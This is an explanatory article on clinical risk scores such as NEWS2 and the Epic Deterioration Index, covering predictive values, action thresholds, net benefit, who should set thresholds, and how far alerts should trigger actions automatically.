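# Clinical risk prediction and the decision to act: thresholds, automation, consent and clinician judgement

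## From a risk score to an action

Clinical risk prediction uses statistical models to estimate how likely a patient is to have a particular event within a set time, such as death on a hospital ward in the next day or a suicide attempt in the next three months. Doctors have always made such estimates in their heads. Hospitals, mental health services and general practices now also compute them from patient records, often for every patient, and many have a set response to a high score. In England, the National Health Service has required acute hospitals to use one such score for all adults since 2019, according to *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*.

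An organisation that wants to act on the estimate, known as a risk score, sets an action threshold, which is the score at or above which staff or software should take a specified action. A patient whose score reaches the threshold gets a flag. A trigger is a rule that starts an action as soon as the flag appears.

### Two scores

Nurses can calculate the English score, the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), without a computer. They measure breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness, and give each 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal. They add 2 points if the patient is on oxygen, so the total ranges from 0 to 20. *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* reproduces the points table, in which a breathing rate of 22 a minute scores 2, a saturation of 95% scores 1 and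 a systolic pressure of 98 scores 2. If everything else is normal, the total is 5, the level at which the Royal College of Physicians, which publishes the score, recommends an urgent clinical review. If the systolic pressure were 102 instead, the total would be 4. At 7, the College recommends a response by a team with critical care skills.

Hundreds of hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, which runs inside the electronic record. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a regression model that uses 31 measures, recalculates every 15 minutes and returns a score from 0 to 100. Its maker, Epic Systems, had not published the details of the model's structure or training when *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* examined it. When Stanford Hospital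 checked the index on its own patients, only about one in five of those flagged at a score of 65 went on to deteriorate, so the score is not a percentage risk, though it is easy to misread as one.

A simple risk score can predict better than one that uses more data and more complex mathematics. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 admissions to seven American hospital campuses. It used the area under the curve, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates above one who does not; 0.5 is no better than chance. The original NEWS, which a nurse can add up on paper, reached 0.829, higher than the Epic index at 0.808. A machine-learning model called eCARTv5 did better than both, at 0.895, though one of the paper's listed affiliations is AgileMD, which sells eCART.

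### Counting hits and false alarms

The area under the curve measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Staff, however, receive flags, and the chance that a flagged patient will have the event depends heavily on how common the event is.

The base rate is the share of a group who will have the event. If it is 1%, then 100 of 10,000 patients will have the event. Sensitivity is the share of those 100 whom the algorithm flags. With a sensitivity of 60%, it flags 60 and misses 40. Specificity is the share of the other 9,900 whom it leaves unflagged. With a specificity of 85%, it leaves 8,415 unflagged and flags 1,485 by mistake. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the event. Here that is 60 of 1,545, or 3.9%, which means about 25 false alarms for each true one.

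Accuracy alone is of very little use when the event is rare. A hospital that flagged nobody would classify 99% of these patients correctly, whereas the algorithm classifies just under 85% correctly.

Now let the base rate rise to 10% and hold everything else still.

| Out of 10,000 patients | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Will have the event | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flagged, and will have it | 60 | 600 |
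| Missed | 40 | 400 |
| Flagged, and will not have it | 1,485 | 1,350 |
| All flagged | 1,545 | 1,950 |
| Positive predictive value | 3.9% | 30.8% |

The same algorithm's flags are now right nearly a third of the time, because a flag multiplies the odds of the event by a fixed factor. That factor is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, which here is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4. Odds of 1 to 99 therefore become 4 to 99, while odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, a probability of 4 in 13.

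In practice, sensitivity and specificity also vary between groups of patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the hypothetical case of an infection test that scores 97% on both measures when researchers compare clear hospital cases with orthopaedic patients, but has 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity in the general population. If one patient in ten is infected, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection on the first pair of figures and 50% on the second. A hospital that buys an algorithm based on figures from elsewhere may therefore find that it performs differently on its own patients.

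For the rarest events, most of a model's positive predictions can be false even when its specificity is very high. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023) fitted models to nearly 26 million outpatient mental health visits. Within 90 days, 0.65% of visits to mental health specialists were followed by a suicide attempt and 0.023% by a death by suicide. When the top 1% of scores were flagged, specificity was about 99% for both events, but the positive predictive value of their fullest model was 11% for attempts and 0.3% for deaths.

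### Prediction is not decision

These measures all describe how well a model forecasts. Deciding whether to act also requires knowing what difference acting would make, which a forecast does not include.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how far the two can come apart. In their invented but medically realistic example, a hospital wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and reserves the treatment for patients with the best outlook. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so the model ranks patients well. Fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the new policy withdraws treatment from the very people it was helping. They die sooner than before, and the model's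 ranking looks even better than it did.

If staff treat the patients at highest risk and the treatment works, many of those patients never have the predicted event, so the model seems to have got worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a model whose predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after its introduction has been useless for decisions, because using it changed nobody's outcome.

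Researchers disagree about how much this counts against ordinary prediction models. In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) respond to an article that argued models without a causal element may be futile or actively harmful. They call that conclusion overstated, because such models are only meant to estimate a probability. That seems a fair defence of the models, but the hospital still needs evidence about the action. *Beyond pCR Prediction*, a 2026 review of models that forecast how breast tumours respond to drugs given before surgery, found that all the models it appraised predict the result of a fixed regimen and none compares treatments.

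### Four choices

Before a risk score can lead to an action, somebody has to choose which event to predict, where to set the threshold for acting, what the action will be, and who can stop it.

The event a model predicts is rarely as simple as its name suggests. Epic's deterioration index predicts whether a patient will need a rapid response call, be transferred to intensive care, have a cardiac arrest or die. Staff decide on calls and transfers, so the model's weights partly reflect which patients clinicians chose to transfer in the past. A patient who needed intensive care but survived without it counts as not having deteriorated.

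Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. In the data of Edelson and colleagues, raising the threshold for Epic's index from 41 to 54 increased the positive predictive value from 6.3% to 14.5% but cut sensitivity from 50.7% to 24.2%. Which threshold is better depends on how much a missed patient matters compared with a needless alarm. Net benefit is meant to express this comparison in one number by subtracting weighted false positives from true positives.

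The response to an alert can matter more than the quality of the score. At Stanford, a score of 65 sent an alert to the patient's nurse and doctor, with instructions to meet, work through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. Gallo and colleagues compared patients whose highest score fell just below 65 with those who just reached it, because the two groups should differ in little except the alert. The rate of emergencies (rapid response calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests) was 10.4 percentage points lower among patients who just reached 65, with a wide margin of error (0.8 to 20.1 points). Death rates did not clearly differ. By contrast, Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that NEWS produced 175,357 on-screen alerts at two Duke University hospitals. Nurses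 ignored 86% of them, and neither transfers to intensive care nor deaths fell measurably.

So the score that ranked patients slightly less accurately in the seven-campus comparison came with the better result. This contrast is only suggestive, because the two studies differ in design and outcome, and alerted staff may decide they no longer need to make a rapid response call.

*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes two studies of one model for predicting nausea after surgery, both in the same Utrecht department. In a randomised trial with 79 anaesthetists and over 12,000 patients, doctors who saw the predicted risk on screen gave more preventive drugs, but their patients were sick just as often. The team then added a treatment recommendation to the predicted risk, and both prescribing and nausea improved. The evidence from the second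 study is somewhat weaker because it compared periods before and after the change, and most of its doctors had already heard the results of the first.

The Stanford instructions were not binding, so a clinician could stop the process by doing nothing. NEWS2 puts more pressure on staff to act, but *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* describes how some hospitals let senior ward nurses stand an alert down, for instance when a treatment plan is already in place, or call for help when a patient scores below the threshold but worries them. At a higher level of automation, software places the order itself, and the order stands unless someone cancels it.

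### One score, three actions

If a model flags 100 psychiatric outpatients and correctly estimates their risk of a suicide attempt at 4%, about four of them will make an attempt and about 96 will not.

The clinic could telephone all 100 patients and help each write a safety plan, a short list of steps to take in a crisis. Ninety-six of those calls would go to people who would not have attempted suicide, which would take some staff time and may surprise some of them. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) cites an economic analysis for American primary care in which this kind of help was cost-effective once 0.8% of flagged patients would attempt suicide. The clinic could instead refer all 100 for cognitive behavioural therapy, for which the threshold in the same analysis was 1.7%. The clinic's rate of 4% exceeds both thresholds, although a shortage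 of therapists might still rule out the therapy.

Or the clinic could admit all 100 to hospital against their will, detaining 96 people who would not have made an attempt. Shortreed and colleagues hold that low predictive values and the potential harm of coercion rule out relying on such models for involuntary holds, but that the models may still usefully guide low-risk help. The estimate is equally accurate in all three versions, and improving the measures above would not help the clinic choose between them. To choose, it would have to know how each action affects the four people who would make an attempt and the 96 who would not.

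### Should the flag start the action?

The first argument for letting an algorithm start the action is that it saves time. Delays in stepping up care are common on wards and, as Edelson and colleagues note, are associated with higher mortality. In their data, half of the deteriorations came with an hour's warning or less at the higher of the two Epic thresholds, and that hour can pass before a busy doctor reads a message. Staff also often don't respond when the response is optional. In a 2026 trial, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, they reassessed or treated only 48% of 2,906 alerted patients within a day. The rate of cardiac arrest on the ward was 1.06% among those patients and 2.07% among the rest. Staff chose which patients to see, so their choices may explain some of the difference, but supporters of automatic triggers would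 argue that the other patients' care should not have depended on those choices.

Another argument for automatic triggers is consistency. Clinicians differ in how readily they intervene, so two patients with the same risk may get different care depending on who is on shift. Letting clinicians correct the score does not reliably help. *Suicide Risk Assessments*, which is otherwise critical of prediction, reports that validity fell when professionals overrode statistical forecasts. Software also rescores every patient through the night, while a nurse with a full ward may overlook one patient's early signs. However, a trigger flags only patients above its threshold, and in the worked example 40 of the 100 patients it was meant to catch were below it.

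One argument for requiring a person's decision is that the score leaves out relevant information. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* points out that NEWS2 compares every patient with average vital signs and ignores how those signs change over time, so a stable patient whose usual readings are abnormal can trigger an alert. Another patient may have chosen comfort care only and not want to be rushed to intensive care.

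Deciding when a risk score should lead to action requires value judgements even when the facts are complete, and a fixed trigger applies the same weights to every patient. Seyedsalehi and Fazel, who defend prediction models, accept that patients and clinicians will weigh a false alarm against a missed case differently, and that a patient with strong support at home may warrant a higher threshold for referral or admission. Patients' histories also affect their views. In interviews for *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm*, most patients favoured the technology, and many of those who were reluctant described earlier mental health care that had been coercive.

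Automation also changes who is accountable for the result. A clinician who orders a transfer can give the patient a reason, hear an objection and be held to account afterwards. An automatic trigger carries out choices that other people made months earlier about which event to predict, where to set the threshold and what action to take. Those people have never met the patient, and if the model is proprietary they may be unable to explain why this patient's score crossed the threshold.

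The two sides disagree most sharply about flagged patients for whom a clinician would take no action. In the example, a clinician who dismissed every flag would be right 1,485 times and wrong 60 times. Much depends on whether people at the bedside can identify those 60, how long they take, and how the action would affect everyone else.

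## The action threshold: what it weighs and who should set it

Where an action threshold should lie depends on how much good the action does for patients who are going to have the event, and how much harm it does to those who are not. Suppose a ward has to decide whether to send a critical care nurse to a patient whose risk of deteriorating is r. If the patient is going to deteriorate, the visit does an amount of good, B. If not, it does an amount of harm, H, because it disturbs the patient, may lead to needless tests and keeps the nurse from somebody else. On average the visit does r × B of good and (1 − r) × H of harm. It is worth making when

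r × B > (1 − r) × H

which rearranges to

r > H / (H + B).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B. If a warranted visit does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Conversely, a ward that visits every patient whose risk is above 10% is implicitly treating one warranted visit as worth nine needless ones. At a threshold of 2%, it would be treating one warranted visit as worth 49 needless ones, at 5% as worth 19, and at 50% as worth one.

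B is the benefit of the action, which may be much smaller than how bad the event is. If a visit always prevented deterioration, with a B of 90 and an H of 1, the threshold would be about 1%. If it worked only one time in ten, B would drop to 9 and the threshold would rise to 10%. The formula also assumes that B is the same for everyone who would have the event. That was not true in the earlier radiotherapy example, where treatment helped the patients with the worst outlook most.

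The risk score has to be a true probability as well. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. Its predictions closely matched the observed death rate up to about 15%, but above 20% they were too high. A hospital that used this model to reserve a risky treatment for patients above 30% would give it to some whose real risk was below 30%. Before setting a threshold on Epic's deterioration index, a hospital would have to find out how many of its own patients deteriorate at each score.

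### Net benefit

Once a hospital has settled on a ratio of harm to benefit, it can judge a whole alert rule by it. Net benefit is the number of patients whom the rule rightly flags, minus the number whom it wrongly flags scaled down by H/B, divided by the number of patients:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / N

Here N is the number of patients, t is the threshold, and t / (1 − t) equals H/B. A net benefit of 0.01 is as good as correctly flagging one patient in every 100 and raising no false alarms.

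In the earlier example of 10,000 patients with a base rate of 1%, the algorithm flagged 60 patients correctly and 1,485 incorrectly. If the flag triggers a fairly mild action, for which the hospital has set a threshold of 2%, each false positive offsets 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.0204, of a true positive. The 1,485 false positives together offset 30.3 of the 60 true positives, which leaves 29.7, or about 0.003 per patient.

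If the same alerts instead started a more burdensome action, with a threshold of 5%, each false alarm would cancel 0.0526 of a true positive, and together they would cancel 78.2. The net benefit would be 60 − 78.2 = −18.2, or about −0.002 per patient. Having no alerts gives a net benefit of zero, so the hospital would do better to switch them off.

The alerts break even at a threshold of 3.9% (60 / 1,545), their positive predictive value. Of the 8,455 patients without a flag, 40 (0.47%) will have the event. If an action is harmless enough to be worth taking at a lower risk than that, the hospital should take it for everybody and ignore the alerts. The alerts are therefore useful only for actions whose threshold lies between roughly 0.5% and 3.9%.

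If a hospital switches to a more burdensome action, it can change the rule to flag fewer patients. Researchers often draw a decision curve, which plots a model's net benefit across a range of thresholds. Each threshold sets both the cut-off for flagging patients and the weight given to false alarms. The curve shows where using the model has a higher net benefit than either acting on everyone or acting on no one, but it cannot show which threshold is right, because that depends on H and B.

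### Three myths

Many published thresholds were set without weighing harms. For *Update of a prediction model for postoperative shoulder stiffness*, four surgeons chose 25%, 15% and 10% as possible thresholds for extra rehabilitation, knowing that about 10% of all patients end up with a stiff shoulder. That base rate doesn't measure how much the exercises help or how tiresome they are, and a patient with a 5% risk might well want them.

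Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, blame such habits on three mistaken beliefs. One is that risk groups are more useful than the risk itself. Grouping separates patients just above a threshold from those just below it, and hides the difference between patients just below it and those far below. A woman who knows that her risk of cancer is 30% may choose differently from one told only that she is "low-risk". Wynants and colleagues make an exception for emergencies, where staff have little time to deliberate and groups with set responses help them act.

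Wynants and colleagues also argue that a statistician cannot work out the best threshold from the data alone. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous from an ultrasound scan, a blood test and a few other facts. They put the chance of death or severe illness at 95% if doctors miss a cancer, 15% if they find it, and 5% if they operate on a benign tumour. The benefit of finding a cancer is therefore 80 percentage points and the harm of a needless operation is 5, so the threshold is 5 / (80 + 5), or about 6%. A statistician who only wanted the fewest wrong classifications in the same data would choose 31%.

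In the ADNEX data, 41% of the women had cancer. At a 6% threshold, the model identifies 98% of the cancers and correctly rules out cancer in 61% of the benign tumours; at 31%, the figures are 88% and 85%. For every 1,000 such women, moving from 6% to 31% would avoid about 140 unnecessary operations and miss about 40 more cancers. By the paper's estimates of harm, about 105 women would die or become severely ill at the 31% threshold, compared with about 80 at 6%. Choosing the threshold that minimises errors assumes that a missed cancer is no worse than an unnecessary operation. A different sample of women might also have produced a different "best" threshold by chance.

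Treating the threshold as part of the model is the remaining myth, because doctors can use one model for decisions that need different thresholds. Major surgery, for example, normally calls for a higher threshold than a scan. Expert bodies also revise or disagree about the threshold for a single decision, as American ones have over statins. Wynants and colleagues therefore want developers to report how a model performs at a range of thresholds. To find that range, they suggest asking people how many needless interventions they would accept to find one true case. Someone who says 16 has a threshold of 6%, and someone more worried about missing a case might go as low as 1%.

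### When patients weigh harms differently

Pauker and Kassirer introduced the threshold formula in 1975 for doctors who must decide on treatment without being sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) reworks the formula for treatments that prevent a future event and adds a term for how the person deciding feels about the outcomes.

Their example is a patient who has had a blood clot in a deep vein or a lung, has taken an anticoagulant for some months, and must decide whether to continue. In the trial they use, 7.1% of patients on placebo had another clot during 6 to 12 months of treatment, against 1.3% on rivaroxaban, a relative reduction of 81.2%. They put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8%.

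If a bleed is as bad as a clot, B is 0.764, because for a patient who would otherwise have another clot, the drug prevents 0.812 clots on average and causes 0.048 bleeds. For anyone else it only causes the bleeds, so H is 0.048. The threshold is 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.764), or 5.9%. Djulbegovic and colleagues reach the same figure more directly by dividing the harm by the reduction in risk, 0.048 / 0.812. They warn against putting the risk of another clot into the 1975 formula as if it were a diagnosis, because that counts the same event twice and gives a threshold of 83%, at which almost nobody would take the drug.

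The calculation accounts for patients' values by multiplying the harm by how bad a bleed is relative to a clot. According to the cited research, most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. But some patients would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which gives a threshold of 0.3%, and others would accept no extra bleeding, so no threshold would suit them. Two patients with the same 3% risk who have read the same trial can therefore rightly make opposite choices.

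The paper also claims that allowing for values brings the formula into line with clinical guidelines, which seems overstated. The guidelines it cites class a five-year risk of up to 3% as low, 15% as intermediate and over 30% as high. Its own thresholds run from 0.3% to 5.9%, so they include only the lowest of those figures. They also come from a trial of a year or less. The criticism that most guideline panels never show how they reached their thresholds is more convincing.

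*Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials* uses T for a single threshold applied to every patient and Tᵢ for a threshold that varies with each patient's values and circumstances.

### Thresholds set by staff time

A service can also set the threshold according to how many alerts its staff can handle. In *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues (2020) estimated the number of alerts for Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 4.3 million members. They ran an existing model for predicting suicide attempts on a year's records, covering 1.4 million mental health visits. Flagging visits in the top 5% of scores would have produced a median of 162 alerts a day across the region, compared with 14 for the top 1% and four for the top 0.5%.

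At the top 5%, sensitivity was 41.3% and the positive predictive value was 6.4%. A manager with staff for only 14 calls a day would have to choose the top 1% instead, regardless of whether the calls helped or distressed patients. If the clinic then hired more staff, the threshold would fall even though the patients were the same. Choosing the top 1% would also leave out people whom a call could help. In the economic analysis described earlier, safety planning was worth its cost at a risk of 0.8%, and the average risk in the top 5% was eight times that.

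Much of the workload came from repeat alerts about the same people. When Kline-Simon and colleagues counted only each patient's first visit, the median number of alerts at the top 5% threshold fell from 162 a day to two. Raising the threshold never reduced alerts by as much, but a service that alerted staff only at first visits would miss patients whose risk rose later.

Matching flags to staff time is hard even when a service cares only about filling its places well. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) models a service with limited places, where people do not always respond to a flag. In its simplest example, each of 100 people has a 10% chance of asking for the service unprompted, and a flag raises that chance to 60%. The algorithm ranks everyone's risk perfectly. If more people ask than there are places, the service chooses among them at random.

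With 40 places, the best policy is to flag the top 60 people. On average, 36 of them and four of the others will ask, which fills every place. With only 10 places, 10 people would ask even if nobody were flagged, but their risk would be average. The best policy is to flag the top 30, so that 25 people compete for the 10 places and most of them are at high risk. Flagging 40 brings in too many people of middling risk, but a small error like this matters little. By the paper's figures, it lowers the average risk of those who get a place only from 0.71 to 0.70.

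Chan and colleagues then simulated a sepsis alert, using records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. A physician assistant covered 200 patients a shift and could check between 10 and 100 of them. When the alert flagged a fixed 20% or 40% of patients at highest risk, up to 40% fewer sepsis patients got treatment in time than with the best threshold for the staff available. The best model also depended on staffing. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, a model with an area under the curve of 0.806 did up to 22.8% better than one with 0.826, because it was more accurate in the part of the range that mattered. These percentages rest on a clinical collaborator's estimates of how staff respond to alerts, so they are less certain than the general point.

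In this model, the only downside of a needless check is the place it takes up. That is reasonable when the action is reviewing a patient's chart and treatment. It would be a poor way to decide on an operation or a drug with serious side effects, because either can injure a patient who didn't need it, even if the hospital has staff to spare.

The two ways of setting the threshold can work together. When nurses are free, the threshold is H / (H + B), and a patient below it should not be visited. When every nurse is busy, a needless visit also keeps the nurse from doing good elsewhere, so H rises. A visit is then worth making only if this patient's risk is higher than that of the patient the nurse would otherwise see. Wynants and colleagues make the same point about waiting lists, where a false positive delays treatment for someone who needs it. A hospital that uses both methods should record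 both thresholds. If it chose 2% but can only reach patients above 5%, the patients in between go without help because of a shortage, and calling them "low-risk" would hide that.

### The argument against leaving it to developers

If setting a threshold always means weighing harm against benefit, it matters who sets it. The argument that software developers should not set it alone has three premises.

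1. Whoever sets an action threshold decides how many needless actions are acceptable for the sake of one warranted action.
2. Such decisions belong to the people who bear the harms.
3. Developers bear few or none of them.

The first premise follows from the formula and holds for anyone who sets a threshold, whatever their reasons. A developer who minimises the number of errors weighs false positives and false negatives equally. A hospital that settles for 14 alerts a day also makes a trade-off between them, as do a guideline panel that picks a round number, a doctor who acts on a hunch and a patient who says they would rather wait and see.

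A developer who supplies only the probability leaves the trade to whoever sets the threshold, but other value judgements remain in the model. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Its designers had to choose whose data to fit it to and what counted as accurate enough. Until 2021, guidelines also recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment made the equation more accurate by one measure, but hospitals objected that it could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant. A modelling choice therefore affected which patients met a threshold that somebody else had set.

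The second premise is easier to dispute. It fits an operation well, because the same person faces the risks of both the disease and the surgery. It can also fit an alert, even though the 60 patients who need the action and the 1,485 who do not are different people, because nobody knows in advance which patients are which. Each flagged patient faces a small chance of a warranted action and a large chance of a needless one, and could in principle decide whether to accept those odds.

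The main difficulty with the premise is that patients are not the only ones who bear a burden. Yu and colleagues imagine a 14-year-old boy who is short but healthy and might gain a couple of centimetres from two years of daily growth hormone injections. The boy may think even that gain worth the effort. His doctor may worry about rare side effects, and the insurer has to pay. If everyone who bears a burden has a say, so does the insurer. The premise is more plausible if it covers only harms to health and leaves decisions about money to whoever is responsible for the shared budget. Even then, people who bear a harm don't necessarily know how likely it is, and they need evidence from others before they can weigh it.

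### Five candidates

Developers know the model best but usually know much less about the action it will start, which could be a phone call in one hospital and a transfer to intensive care in another. They may also have a reason to set the threshold low, since a missed case reflects badly on the product while the customer's staff deal with the false alarms. The third premise therefore looks sound for developers, as long as it concerns harm to health. They can still help by publishing results at many thresholds. The trade-press article *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposed label that would go further by showing how a tool behaves in test cases where values conflict, because a model's output may match what most insurers would choose but not what most patients would.

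A hospital chooses the action and employs the people who carry it out, so it is better placed to estimate H and B. It also pays for staff time, and its patients can hold it to account. But it may treat a limit set by its budget as a judgement about what is good for the patient, which is another reason to record the two thresholds separately.

Guideline bodies can review all the trials and set the same threshold for every hospital, as they do for statins and for referral to kidney specialists. Their members do not bear the harms either, so by the second premise their authority has to come from consulting those who do. Few panels' thresholds show any sign of this, but Djulbegovic and colleagues single out the ninth edition of the American College of Chest Physicians' guidelines on preventing clots. Its panel reviewed research on patients' values and stated that it gave a serious bleed the same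 weight as another clot, so anyone who disagrees can redo the calculation with a different weight. Riley and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers choose thresholds before the analysis, with help from clinical experts and patient groups.

Clinicians know facts about the individual patient that the score leaves out. They also have their own interests, because they do the extra work and take the blame for a missed case. Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest that doctors' differing thresholds explain part of the large variation in medical practice, and cite some evidence that theories of regret predict doctors' decisions better than the standard formula does. A doctor who dreads missing a case will set a low threshold for everyone, though patients may not share that dread. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors' valuations tend to differ from those of patients, and hold that patients'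 valuations ultimately matter more.

Patients have the strongest claim under the second premise, because their health is at stake whether or not the clinician acts. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* warns that software may bring back paternalism, with the computer assumed to know best. It argues that most algorithms recommend whatever extends life the most, when a patient may prefer whatever causes the least pain. Developers of such software have therefore already chosen a goal for treatment, and the patient might have chosen a different one.

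Finding out what patients want is difficult, however. One established method, the standard gamble, asks a person to choose between living some years in poor health and taking a gamble that leads either to the same number of years in normal health or to immediate death. The interviewer changes the odds until the person finds the two options equally good. Someone who reaches that point at a 90% chance of normal health values the poor health at 0.9, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (normal health). Yu and colleagues point out that these interviews take a long time and that the answers change with the wording. Surveys and group discussions are cheaper, but their averages may not match an individual patient's preferences. Some people will have no settled preference, so every service needs a default.

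The argument shows that developers should not set thresholds alone, and it applies almost as well to hospitals or guideline panels that consult nobody. It does not show that patients should set every threshold themselves. A sensible division would be for developers to report performance across a range of thresholds, and for a guideline body or hospital to choose a default together with patients and publish the ratio of harm to benefit behind it. Individual patients could then change the threshold for their own treatment. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes the need to specify an algorithm's values as an opportunity, because people must then state those values openly, whereas the values behind ordinary medical decisions often stay unspoken or are left to professionals.

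### Fifteen clinicians and clozapine

A study of early psychosis shows how much can depend on whom researchers ask. Around a quarter of people with a first episode of psychosis do not get better on ordinary antipsychotic drugs. Clozapine is the only drug licensed for them, but they often start it 5 to 10 years late. *Development and initial evaluation of a clinical prediction model* (Farooq, Hattle and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that uses seven facts, such as age and drug use, to predict which patients will be resistant to ordinary treatment. The team built it from the records of 1,081 patients in two British studies. Its area under the curve was 0.69 after correction for overfitting, and the team had not yet tested it on new patients.

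Fifteen clinicians read two case descriptions and said they would prescribe clozapine in place of an ordinary drug only if the risk of treatment resistance was at least 50%. At that threshold the model had almost no net benefit, because it correctly identified very few resistant patients. It did better at a threshold of about 30%, but more people who did not need clozapine would then receive it.

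The threshold formula implies that a clinician who insists on 50% believes needless clozapine does as much harm as early clozapine does good. At 30%, the good would have to be about 2.3 times the harm. Farooq and colleagues attribute the clinicians' caution to reluctance to prescribe the drug and suggest better training. They cite a study in which 82% of patients who started clozapine within 2.8 years responded to it, compared with 31% of those who started later. The study was observational, and patients who started late may have differed in other ways, but such evidence could properly change a clinician's estimate of B.

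Training would be the wrong remedy if the clinicians already knew the evidence but took the harms more seriously. The model's better performance at 30% is also not a reason to choose 30%. Lowering the threshold reduces the weight on false alarms, which raises the calculated net benefit of any given set of flags. It would be circular to choose the threshold at which a model seems useful and then defend the model by its usefulness.

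A group of people with psychosis and a carer advised the researchers throughout and helped to write the two cases, but the researchers put the question about the threshold to clinicians. People who would take the drug might have answered differently, and it is hard to guess in which direction. Someone who had lost several years to drugs that did not work might accept clozapine at a 20% risk, while someone frightened of its side effects might refuse it at 70%. Guideline bodies also influenced the decision. Clinicians whom the team interviewed said that existing treatment guidelines still applied, and that a high score did not permit them to prescribe clozapine outside its licence.

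### Equal treatment, scarce staff and patients nobody has asked

Two patients with the same risk can reasonably have different treatment thresholds if they feel differently about bleeding. Medicine already lets one patient refuse a drug that another takes, and a uniform threshold would suit one of them badly. Varying the threshold can still look unfair, because the health service seems to be treating like cases differently. That objection is much stronger when the variation comes from clinicians or hospitals, because then it has nothing to do with what the patient wants.

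Confident, well-informed patients will find it easier to change a threshold than those who are ill, exhausted or unused to arguing with doctors. Bad experiences, such as coercive care, also shape what patients ask for. If a service treats the resulting reluctance as a fixed preference and offers these patients less, they lose out again. A common default threshold protects against some of this, provided staff offer it to everyone and the hospital checks which groups depart from it most often.

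When staff are scarce, the case for letting patients set their own threshold is strong if they want less care than the default and weaker if they want more. A patient who raises her threshold declines a visit she would have had by default, which takes nothing from anyone else and may free a nurse. If she lowers it, she asks for a visit that might otherwise go to someone at greater risk. The hospital, which is answerable to both patients, should then weigh her wishes against the other's needs. Even when places are scarce, hospitals do not always give them to the patients with the highest scores. Chan and colleagues assume random allocation partly because some services hold that everyone who asks deserves an equal chance.

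Staff cannot ask patients about a threshold before the algorithm has flagged them, so in most settings a service should use two. It can set a low threshold for starting a conversation, which does little harm, and each patient's values can determine the higher one for treatment. In the clot example, a clinic might call in everyone with a risk above 0.3%, the lowest threshold in the range, and then ask how each of them feels about bleeding. The conversation also has an H, since it takes staff time and may frighten people, so the service will need to consult a group of patients about where to set the lower threshold.

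On a hospital ward there may be no time to talk, and a deteriorating patient may be too ill to discuss trade-offs. Staff can ask some questions on admission, such as whether the patient would want intensive care, and use the default for everything else.

Neither arrangement reaches patients whom the algorithm doesn't flag. If clinicians discuss testing only with patients whose risk is at least 2%, a patient with a 1% risk won't hear about the test, even if she would gladly have accepted the chance that it was unnecessary. A service can find out how many such patients there are only by asking some of those it doesn't flag.

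## How much should happen automatically when a threshold is crossed

Once a hospital has chosen an action threshold, it has to decide what its software should do when a patient crosses it. The software can leave the score in the record for somebody to find, or call a team without anyone's approval. The table lists seven arrangements, from least to most automatic.

| Level | Hospital example | How a person can stop it |
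|---|---|---|
| Score shown on request | A doctor adds up NEWS2 for a patient who worries her | There is nothing to stop, because no action follows unless she takes it |
| Score always visible | A colour beside each patient's name shows the risk | Ignore the colour |
| Interruptive alert | A pop-up tells the doctor that a patient has a kidney injury | Click once to dismiss it |
| Message to a second team | Nurses outside the hospital read the record and decide whether to call the ward | The nurse reads the record and makes no call |
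| Direct summons | Software sends a message to the response team's phones | The team checks and decides not to come, or ward staff send it away |
| Default order | The system orders a palliative care consultation | The doctor notices the order and cancels it in time |
| No clinician step | Software silences further alerts about a patient for six hours | Staff must know about the silence and call for help themselves |

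With a pop-up or a second team, somebody has to agree before anything happens to the patient, whereas a direct summons or a default order goes ahead unless somebody objects. The difference matters most on a busy night, when messages will most likely go unanswered.

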